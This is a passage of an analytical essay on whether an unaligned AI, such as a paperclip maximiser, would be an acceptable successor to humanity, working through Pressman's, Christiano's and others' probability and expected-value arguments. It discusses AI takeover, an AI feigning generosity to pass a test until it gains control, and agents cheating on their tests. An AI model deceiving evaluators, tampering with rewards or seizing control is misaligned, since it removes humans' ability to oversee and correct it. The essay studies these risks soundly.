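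Pressman is sceptical because he expects a powerful planner with human aims to produce a different future from a planner picked at random from all plausible machines. If the planner with human aims got far enough ahead, selection might never erase the difference. Moravec's argument also depends on there being one best design. If there is, and it wants only to make more of itself, we would have reason to regret that our descendants and our AI successors both converged on that design, but we would still have reason to care what happened before they did.

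The comparison with children also assumes a resemblance that a machine might not have. Pressman credits Yudkowsky with noticing that earlier writing on machine successors assumed a mind able to replace us would be enough like us for us to envy its future. A paperclip maximiser would be our creation, but it would have inherited little from us. Pressman quotes a remark that if something wants him to consider it his descendant, it had better consider him its ancestor.

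### Whether other people would pass the same test

Hanson applies the fear of AI values to future humans, and Carlsmith applies it to people alive today. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile suggests that small differences between goals become enormous when a powerful agent, whether human or machine, pursues them to the limit.

A classical utilitarian wants the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, while a negative utilitarian wants only to reduce suffering. Both support hospitals and oppose torture, and they might agree all their lives about where to donate. With unlimited power, though, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would rid it of everything that could suffer. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines near San Francisco that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland. A passenger can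 take any of the trains along the shared track, but the lines then divide and end in towns far apart.

Carlsmith has friends who think it would be fine to repeat one perfect experience for ever, or to live in a convincing simulation. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of how to ruin the future, so by his standard these friends are in effect paperclip maximisers. Even people who care only about pleasure might disagree about which kind is best, and each would then see the others' ideal universe as a failure. The problem is worse among egoists, because each wants good things for a different person.

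Yudkowsky's allies could say that human values would converge if people reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Soares predicts that the first AIs will be a tangle of conflicting drives, and that what they end up wanting will depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith points out that this describes people well. Someone who followed the reasoning to its end would trust nobody else with the future, and wouldn't trust even themselves after reading a book or falling in love, because doing so might change their values slightly.

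Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they had the whole universe to arrange. That seems right, and it makes the extreme form of the fragility argument hard to accept, since these people's values differ from ours and the results would still be worth something. If small differences between people needn't make the future worthless, some differences between people and AIs may not either. But this doesn't help the 2018 commenter, because it is a reason to be more hopeful about near misses, and a paperclip maximiser isn't one.

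Carlsmith also suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining one agent in charge of everything. People with different values can live together partly because nobody has to find out what their neighbour would do as dictator of the galaxy. A reader of his essay added that if gaining powerful agents with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be bad for us too. When the world had 800 million people, each had ten times the share of its power that each of eight billion has, but hardly anyone would be better off in the smaller world. The reader was similarly unworried about adding eight billion AIs, each nine times as powerful as a person, which would leave humans with a tenth of the power.

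The reader made an exception for AIs that were warlike or that united against humans, and these are the cases that most worry other people. More people also means more inventors, doctors and customers, who benefit us whatever they want for themselves. AIs might do the same while they traded with us. Carlsmith warns that a variety of powerful AIs isn't enough to make the future good, because at least some of the power has to belong to agents that want something worthwhile. He imagines rival maximisers of staples and drawing pins that fight and trade in a complex economy of their own, and points out that all the humans could still be dead.

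### Respect without approval

Carlsmith thinks we may owe AIs with unfamiliar values more than toleration if they come to live among us. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a sufficiently advanced AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The proposal gives every living human some influence over the result. Carlsmith asks why it should include only humans if, by then, there are AIs whose interests count morally. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice, and if we excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, we would have the same reason to exclude many humans.

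Carlsmith does not conclude that we should be happy with whatever our successors want. He returns to his imaginary sect of kind, law-abiding people who collect paperclips, and supposes that they are cleverer and better organised than everyone else. They become richer and more numerous without cheating or hurting anybody, until they control most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a large, secure estate, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith calls this "a catastrophic waste of potential".

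Carlsmith thinks the waste would justify competing with the sect, much as one country might race another to settle empty land, but wouldn't justify force. So someone can respect the paperclip collectors and defend their right to their garages while still hoping they don't get the galaxies. His case for tolerance doesn't support the commenter's claim that the paperclips themselves wouldn't be so bad.

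Christiano makes a related distinction between caring about an AI's welfare and being happy with whatever it chooses to do. He worries that compassionate people who argue for the welfare of AIs will inadvertently argue for giving them control too. If a paperclip maximiser could suffer, its interests would count morally, which would be a good reason not to torture it but hardly a reason to give it control of the Milky Way.

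### Whether an AI would care about other minds

People sometimes accuse those who worry about AI of caring only about humans. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares replies, much like Yudkowsky, that he would welcome strange minds having fun of their own, but that the wish for them to flourish is a human value that an AI might not have.

He tells a story in which travellers from Earth meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The humans are delighted to have company, but the drones want to kill them and lay eggs in their corpses. Because the humans are too powerful for that, the drones offer to trade. The humans ask whether all sentient beings naturally respect one another. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing." The humans' concern for the Ant Queen gives her no reason to care about them.

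Soares distinguishes a narrow desire, such as his own liking for vanilla ice cream, from the broad desire that everyone should have the ice cream they like. He isn't asking AIs to like vanilla. But he thinks expecting them to acquire the broad desire automatically is the same kind of mistake as expecting them to acquire the narrow one, because a desire that concerns everyone can still be one that only a few kinds of mind have.

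He also denies that an AI's values would be good just because they were complicated. In another story, an AI trained to predict text becomes superintelligent, burns the Earth and every nearby alien world for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets never say the same thing twice, but nobody is watching, and the AI feels nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to paperclips only because they are all alike.

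The argument also makes the commenter's generosity towards the maximiser look odd, because the commenter could take some pleasure in the flourishing of a mind nothing like their own and the maximiser could not. If people gave it the universe out of goodwill towards unfamiliar minds, it would prevent any more of them from arising wherever it could make paperclips.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano agreed that concern for others doesn't come automatically, but he thought Soares was too sure that AIs would have none. Humans care slightly about creatures too weak to offer them anything in return. As Christiano understands Yudkowsky's view, humans became kind through a series of accidents, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict one another. On this view, aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of ending up kind, and AIs almost none. Christiano found this unconvincing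 because the one intelligent species we have observed did end up with some kindness.

Soares doubted that human kindness is as simple as Christiano thinks. He might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them become wiser and learn about friendship. Christiano replied that people who want to help a creature usually try something else if it objects to their plans. Another participant would spend a large share of their money to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. Someone else asked why an AI with a tiny preference for kindness shouldn't also have a tiny preference for watching its enemies suffer.

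A tiny preference for kindness in an AI might be enough to save people, but the AI would still use nearly all the galaxies for whatever it mainly wanted. To compare such an AI with our own descendants, we need to know what it would mainly want.

### A successor trained on human culture

In his 2025 essay, Pressman separates two outcomes that people often treat as one. Machines kill everybody in both, which he calls an atrocity. In one, a paperclip maximiser then turns everything into meaningless squiggles. In the other, the machines are a new intelligent species that began as models trained on human culture and, like people, enjoys learning. He values a universe settled by this species at about 70 per cent of one settled by humans. He didn't derive the figure from anything, and he presents it as biased in our favour.

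A reader objected that an AI could have values very close to ours and still produce almost nothing we would want if it pursued them hard enough. So the 70 per cent depends on the successor having the right traits. Pressman took his list of traits from Yudkowsky, who had told an interviewer that a good future would contain "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". Pressman replaced "having fun" with three traits that he thought fun required, and separately estimated whether there would be more than one being, as "each other" implies.

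| Trait | Probability | Pressman's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The successors are conscious | 80% | Language models seem self-aware, though it is unclear whether they feel anything |
| There is more than one of them | 90% | Slow communication between stars would split even a single mind |
| They care about one another | 99% | Beings that want fun will want to have it together |
| They get bored | 90% | Any working agent needs some way to break out of repetitive loops |
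| They don't tamper with their own rewards | 80% | Developers may have to solve this problem before AIs can do general work |
| They keep looking for new things to learn | 90% | Successful AI agents have tended to seek out new tasks to learn from |

Some of these figures depend heavily on how developers build the AI. Pressman thinks an AI is less likely to be conscious the more it relies on tree search, in which a program works through branching sequences of possible actions. His estimate for reward tampering may be too hopeful, because the agents in Vaid's experiments were capable programmers and many still cheated on their tests. Developers can evidently build useful agents without first solving the problem. The figure for caring is high only because Pressman assumes that the successors want to have fun. Machines that wanted something else might cooperate just as well without caring about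 one another.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Pressman multiplies the six probabilities to find the chance that a successor has every trait:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

His figure of 4 in 10 million for the classic paperclip outcome comes from multiplying the chances that each trait is missing:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

He lowers the first result, 46 per cent, to about a third because his list leaves out other things people value. He also considers a feeling of free will, which he thinks successors have an even chance of having, but leaves it out of the calculation because he doesn't think a good future requires it. Including it would have halved the 46 per cent to 23 per cent.

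As his readers pointed out, both results hold only if the traits are independent. To see how much this matters, imagine a thousand possible successors that match Pressman's six estimates. Of these, 200 aren't conscious, 100 are solitary, 10 don't care about others, 100 never get bored, 200 tamper with their rewards and 100 stop learning.

If no successor has more than one of these defects, 710 of the thousand are defective and 290 have every trait. But the defects might overlap as much as possible. The 200 that aren't conscious could be the same 200 that tamper with their rewards, and all the other defects could occur among them, which would leave 800 with every trait. So Pressman's estimates are compatible with any chance from 29 to 80 per cent that a successor has all six traits.

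The other result is even less secure. If the defects go together, the ten successors that don't care about others could also lack everything else, and the chance of a successor with none of the traits would be 1 per cent, or 25,000 times Pressman's figure. If the defects never all coincide, the chance would be zero. Some clustering seems likely, because a single design choice could affect several traits at once. An AI built mainly around tree search might be less likely to be conscious and less likely to get bored in anything like the way humans do.

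If value is fragile, so that losing one essential trait ruins the future, the chance that at least one trait is missing matters more than the chance that all are. That chance is 54 per cent if the traits are independent, as Pressman assumes, and without that assumption it could be anything from 20 to 71 per cent. Someone who accepts all his estimates could therefore think a worthless future more likely than not.

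Someone who thinks the values of the traits add up would be much more hopeful. If each trait contributed a sixth of the value, the average successor would have about 88 per cent of the possible value. This is the mean of the six probabilities, and it holds whether or not the traits are independent. The difference between 46 and 88 per cent comes entirely from how much value one thinks is left when a single trait is lost, not from any disagreement about AI.

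Pressman also judges that a good successor is worth 70 per cent of a human future. If every successor that lacked even one trait were worthless, the average value would be 0.46 × 0.7, or about 32 per cent of a human future. This assumes the traits are independent. If they are not, the average could be anywhere from about 20 to 56 per cent.

The traits also don't rule out a paperclip maximiser, which could have all six. Its machines could be conscious, live around many stars and be fond of one another. Some of the successors in Pressman's 46 per cent might therefore be filling the universe with paperclips.

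Such a maximiser would be better than an unconscious one while it kept these traits, but it would keep them only as long as they helped it make paperclips. One of Pressman's readers pointed out that an AI that didn't value its own consciousness could get rid of it later. A successor that deserved close to 70 per cent would have to want its people to stay conscious and fond of one another even when that meant fewer paperclips.

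## Deciding when the outcome cannot be reversed

If a paperclip maximiser took over the universe, nobody could reverse it. People therefore have to decide which AIs to build while unsure how likely a worthless goal is and how bad the result would be. They can take both into account by comparing the expected scores of the options, as the maximiser does when it chooses between plans.

### Christiano's test for a good successor

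Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and an aligned AI scores 1, the gamble is worth

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

so an AI passes if its future would be worth more than 0.9. An aligned AI passes automatically, because people who hand control to it don't really give anything up.

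Extinction might deserve a score above 0, because aliens or some later species on Earth might make good use of a universe we had left empty. If extinction is worth e, the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.1e, and an AI would need to score more than that. If e is 0.5, for example, it would need to score more than 0.95.

Christiano is thinking mainly about the other stars and galaxies, and leaves aside what happens to people on Earth. Counting the deaths makes the test much harder to pass for an AI that would kill everyone. Suppose everyone's death lowers an outcome's score by k. The gamble has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and the AI is certain to, so the AI's use of the universe would have to be worth more than 0.9 + 0.9k. If k is 0.1, that means more than 0.99. If k is more than about 0.11, the AI would have to use the universe better than people with an aligned AI would.

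The 10 per cent figure is also only an example. If an attempt to build an aligned AI carried a 50 per cent risk of extinction, an AI worth 0.6 would be the better choice, even though it fails Christiano's test. He calls a good successor a plausible "Plan B" for this kind of situation, where alignment turns out to be very difficult.

When he wrote the essay, Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25 per cent of the expected value that people lose by failing to align it. He said more thought could move the figure to 0 or above 90 per cent. In an exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt gave a similar estimate of 10 to 30 per cent for AIs that take over, but 50 to 90 per cent for aliens. Barnett found it bizarre to rate AIs lower, since developers train them on human writing and try to align them, and nobody does either for aliens. But Greenblatt's lower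 figure is for AIs that have seized control, and he thinks better of those that don't.

An average of 25 per cent could describe very different situations. If every unaligned AI were worth 0.25, none would be a good successor, and there would be no point in choosing between them. If a quarter of them were worth 1 and the rest were worthless, the average would be the same, but being able to pick a good one would raise the expected score from 0.25 to 1. This helps to explain why Christiano's best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy is which AIs are good successors.

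### An unaligned AI that might pass

Christiano's main example of a possible good successor is a simulated civilisation. People could simulate an Earth-like world until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. He calls the plan implausible and uses it to think about what we owe to minds unlike our own. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its home and receive one from another civilisation, and none would have to accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

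Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by keeping their own world and taking another. Christiano would therefore watch what the simulated people did when they had the same choice, and release only those who would give control to others rather than risk extinction. They would also have to choose carefully whom to trust, because a civilisation that handed its world to anyone would be no better than a randomly chosen one. A participant in the discussion doubted that we understand alien societies well enough to predict any of this, and thought predicting it might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

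A paperclip maximiser wouldn't give up a planet's iron out of kindness, so it should fail the test. But if it suspected a test, it would pretend to be generous until it had control. Christiano accepts that his argument depends on whether a civilisation could look nice and then cheat. If it could, people might mistake a maximiser for a good successor.

### What it is worth to avoid paperclips

In the 2018 discussion, Christiano rated a paperclip universe halfway between extinction and flourishing, and the commenter suggested 99 per cent of the way to flourishing. If extinction scores 0, flourishing scores 1 and paperclips score c, removing a probability p of the paperclip outcome gains p × (1 − c), assuming things would otherwise go well. That gain is 0.5p with Christiano's score and 0.01p with the commenter's.

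| Score for the paperclip universe | Gain from removing a 10% risk of it | Cut in extinction risk worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.1 percentage points |

At 0.5, preventing the paperclip outcome is still one of the most important things anyone could do. At 0.99, removing a 10 per cent risk of it would do less good than cutting the risk of extinction from asteroids or nuclear war by 0.2 percentage points.

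A score of 0.99 would also make the paperclip maximiser a good successor. Someone who held that view would rather hand it the universe for certain than take a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 2 per cent chance of extinction. Few people would make that choice. A person's choices across a series of such gambles would show what score they really give the outcome.

### Pressman's two buttons

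Pressman's 2025 essay offers a choice between two buttons. Button one represents a 30-year pause in AI development, with a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95 per cent of people. The survivors can't industrialise again, because their ancestors have used up the fossil fuels that were easy to reach, and a small population lives on Earth until it dies out. Button two represents going ahead with AI, with a 10 per cent chance that machines kill everyone and settle the universe themselves. Pressman values their universe at 0.7 of a human one. If the permanent collapse scores 0, the totals are

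button one: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

button two: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97

Pressman would press button two. It's also better for people alive today, since it kills 10 per cent of them on average, while button one kills about 14 per cent.

He adds that he would press button one if the machines were paperclip maximisers, but his figures don't support this. A worthless successor lowers button two's score to 0.90, still above button one's 0.85. The effect is limited because the AI takes over only one time in ten, and the risk of collapse is larger.

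Pressman could justify pressing button two for the successor he describes and button one for a paperclip maximiser if one of his assumptions were different. The table gives the range in which this would make sense, with everything else unchanged.

| Assumption | Range in which both choices make sense |
|---|---|
| Score for the paperclip universe | Below −0.5 |
| Score for a collapsed humanity | Between one third and 0.8 |
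| Risk of collapse during a pause | Between 3% and 10% |
| Risk of the same collapse if AI goes ahead | Between about 6% and 12% |

A score below −0.5 would require the maximiser's machines to suffer so much that their universe was more than half as bad as a flourishing one is good. This is possible if suffering helps them work, but claiming that it would happen is a much stronger claim than saying that paperclips are worthless.

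If outcomes are scored by the amount of life they contain, Pressman's own estimate of the population after a collapse rules out a score of one third. He imagines 580 million people alive at any time for a million years, or 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years of life, and compares this with Bostrom's lower estimate of 10³⁴ years if humanity settles the universe. The first figure is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ of the second. Someone who mainly wants the human species to survive might still score the collapse well above a third. So might someone who thinks aliens would probably make good use of the galaxies, since a collapsed humanity would leave the galaxies to them and a maximiser wouldn't.

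The most plausible correction is to the risk of war. Pressman includes nuclear war only in button one, but countries would still have nuclear weapons if AI development went ahead. If going ahead carried an 8 per cent risk of the same collapse before any AI could take over, button two would be worth about 0.89 with his successor and 0.83 with a paperclip maximiser. Pressman would then be right to switch. A similar correction to button one would favour going ahead, because an AI built after the pause might also kill everyone.

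Pressman doesn't claim to be certain of his premises, and asks readers to judge the choice separately from whether it resembles the real one. He also says that few of us are pure utilitarians, and that a successor offering a tiny share of what we want shouldn't be acceptable just because the universe is enormous. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain the switch, since 0.90 is more than 0.85 even when the successor offers nothing.

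### Keeping the choice open

Christiano thinks people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. His reason is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. People couldn't take the universe back after giving it to an unaligned AI. With an aligned AI, they could spend longer thinking about what kind of universe they wanted, and could still decide to give it to a very different kind of mind.

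Suppose the galaxies could go either to our own descendants, which would be worth 6 points, or to a new kind of AI, which would be worth 10 points if it were conscious and 0 if it weren't. If the chances are even, the AI is worth 5 points on average, so someone who had to choose today should choose our descendants. If people could first find out whether the AI was conscious, they would get 10 points half the time and 6 points the other half. That averages 8 points, 2 more than choosing today. Waiting would still be better if it carried a risk of losing everything in the meantime, as long as that risk was less than 25 per cent.

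A reader used this argument against Barnett's claim that alignment work may be roughly neutral for someone who cares about total welfare. The reader said people could still let AIs with unfamiliar values spread through the universe if that turned out to be good. Barnett replied that this arbitrarily favours the values of the human species. The present generation will be replaced anyway. It can die of old age over several decades and leave the world to the next generation of humans, or it can develop advanced AI, which might replace it but might also let it live much longer. Delay is therefore not neutral, and it preserves options only for people who think human values are special.

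Greenblatt partly agreed. He wrote that human control preserves option value from your point of view only if you expect the people in charge to see things somewhat as you do and to make reasonable choices. But he thinks enough of them would, because over time some people will think hard about their values, with advice from minds much cleverer than ours. He imagines that 10 per cent of wealth belongs to people who want to do as much good as possible and the rest to people who compete for status. The second group might spend its money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars and sell most of the universe's computing power cheaply to the first, so a minority could create most of the value.

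Greenblatt also argued that Barnett's view gives people a reason to keep control. If most humans would waste the universe on their own consumption, someone who cared about total welfare should campaign for humanity to give most of its resources to a carefully designed AI whose moral views nearly everyone found reasonable. Such an AI would probably do far better than whichever one happened to seize power, but people can choose it only while they are still in charge.

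How long to wait depends on what else could go wrong. Greenblatt thinks someone concerned with the far future should keep delaying advanced AI as long as each extra year reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than that year's other dangers add to it. He guessed that delay would stop being worthwhile when another year removed between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points of risk. Barnett would go ahead much sooner, partly because of what people alive today would lose by waiting.

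The score for paperclips also affects whether to wait. Suppose each year of delay adds a 0.05 percentage point risk of permanent collapse from other causes, and that the feared AI is a paperclip maximiser. If paperclips score 0, another year of delay must reduce the risk of paperclips by more than 0.05 points to be worthwhile. If they score 0.5, it must reduce that risk by more than 0.1 points, and if they score 0.99, by more than 5 points. Someone who agreed with the commenter would therefore have almost no reason to wait.

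### Whether anyone would use the option

An option is worth little if the people who hold it won't use it well. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes this point about human extinction. A terrible future is likely to be one in which nobody has both the power and the wish to stop it, because if such people were in charge, it probably wouldn't have become so terrible. This weakens the argument that we should keep civilisation going, even if we aren't sure the future will be good, because our descendants can end it if it turns out badly.

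One reader of that essay imagined paperclip maximisers who put off making paperclips to reflect on whether they should be green or blue. This would keep their options open, but none of those options would be any good to us. The same reader didn't trust humanity to make the choices that reader would make, since people might accept vast suffering for some greater good, or want to punish their enemies for ever.

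In the example with 6 and 10 points, suppose the people in charge have only a one in four chance of acting on what they learn. Waiting is then worth 6.5 points instead of 8, and it would be a mistake if the risk of disaster were above about 8 per cent. Lukas Gloor, whom the essay quotes, thinks option value is a much weaker argument for preventing extinction than people often suppose, but he gives it some weight because our descendants will know more about the world than we do.

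In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) also doubts that survival will lead to a very good future by default. He thinks humanity probably has a better than 80 per cent chance of avoiding extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI, outcomes he treats as worth roughly zero. But he expects a future where humanity survives to be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 per cent and a tenth, removing all the remaining risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent.

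These figures would lower Christiano's bar. If people with an aligned AI would achieve only a tenth of what is possible, a good successor would need to achieve 9 per cent of it. However, MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target, and an AI with a goal that nobody chose seems even less likely to hit it than people who are trying to. MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state of society that could guide itself towards the best outcomes, rather than committing now to a particular vision of the future. Such a society would perhaps have little risk of catastrophe and keep many moral views and possible futures open.

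In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that scoring futures as fractions of the best one can make a good future look barren. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still contain an enormous number of happy lives, and a paperclip universe with none might get a similar score, so we can't judge from a low score alone whether a future would be good to live in.

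### Human takeover and AI takeover

An aligned AI keeps options open for whoever controls it, and that may be very few people. *Misalignment or misuse?* presents this as a dilemma: a misaligned AI might take power from everyone, but an aligned one could give some people enough power to rule everyone else, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. Christiano's test gives an aligned AI a score of 1. If there were a 20 per cent chance that it led to a permanent dictatorship worth 0.3, it would be worth 0.86 on average. The gamble would then be worth 0.77, so more unaligned AIs would pass the test.

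It is uncertain whether a takeover by humans or by AI would be worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) leans towards AI takeover being less bad. It argues that evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers reward AIs for being kind and honest and can watch them much more closely. But most humans and most AIs wouldn't seize power, so the comparison should be between those that would. If an AI seized power, its training would have failed in some way, but it might still have good values and have failed only to learn that it should accept human control. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which an AI seems less likely to be.

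Forethought also gives a reason to doubt its conclusion. Developers may train future AIs mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward them more for using resources well and finishing on time than for being kind. Such AIs might use much of the universe for something worthless to people, though Forethought expects them to care about some good things too.

Several people who replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong thought its conclusion depended on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, an AI that takes over will probably be fairly nice. If it is hard, a capable AI may only be pretending to be nice, so its good behaviour will reveal little about what it would do with power. Good behaviour by present AIs is therefore better evidence for the essay's conclusion if those AIs can't yet plan such a deception.

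Another commenter thought the main difference was that people could recover from a dictatorship. Society might improve as long as some humans were alive, but extinction would end that chance. Others hoped that a dictator would eventually die, or would care little about distant galaxies and let people there live as they liked. But a dictatorship could also be permanent, because a dictator with very advanced AI might never die, and one who wanted to live as long as possible would have a reason to send machines to collect those galaxies' energy.

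The case for preferring an AI takeover to a human dictatorship barely applies to a paperclip maximiser, whatever its merits for other AIs, because the maximiser has no kindness left over from its training. Its one advantage over a human dictator is that it wouldn't be cruel for the sake of cruelty. Suppose an ordinary dictatorship is worth 0.3, a sadistic one is worth −1, and paperclips are worth 0. Someone forced to choose between the dictator and the maximiser should then choose the dictator unless the chance that the dictator is sadistic is more than about 23 per cent.
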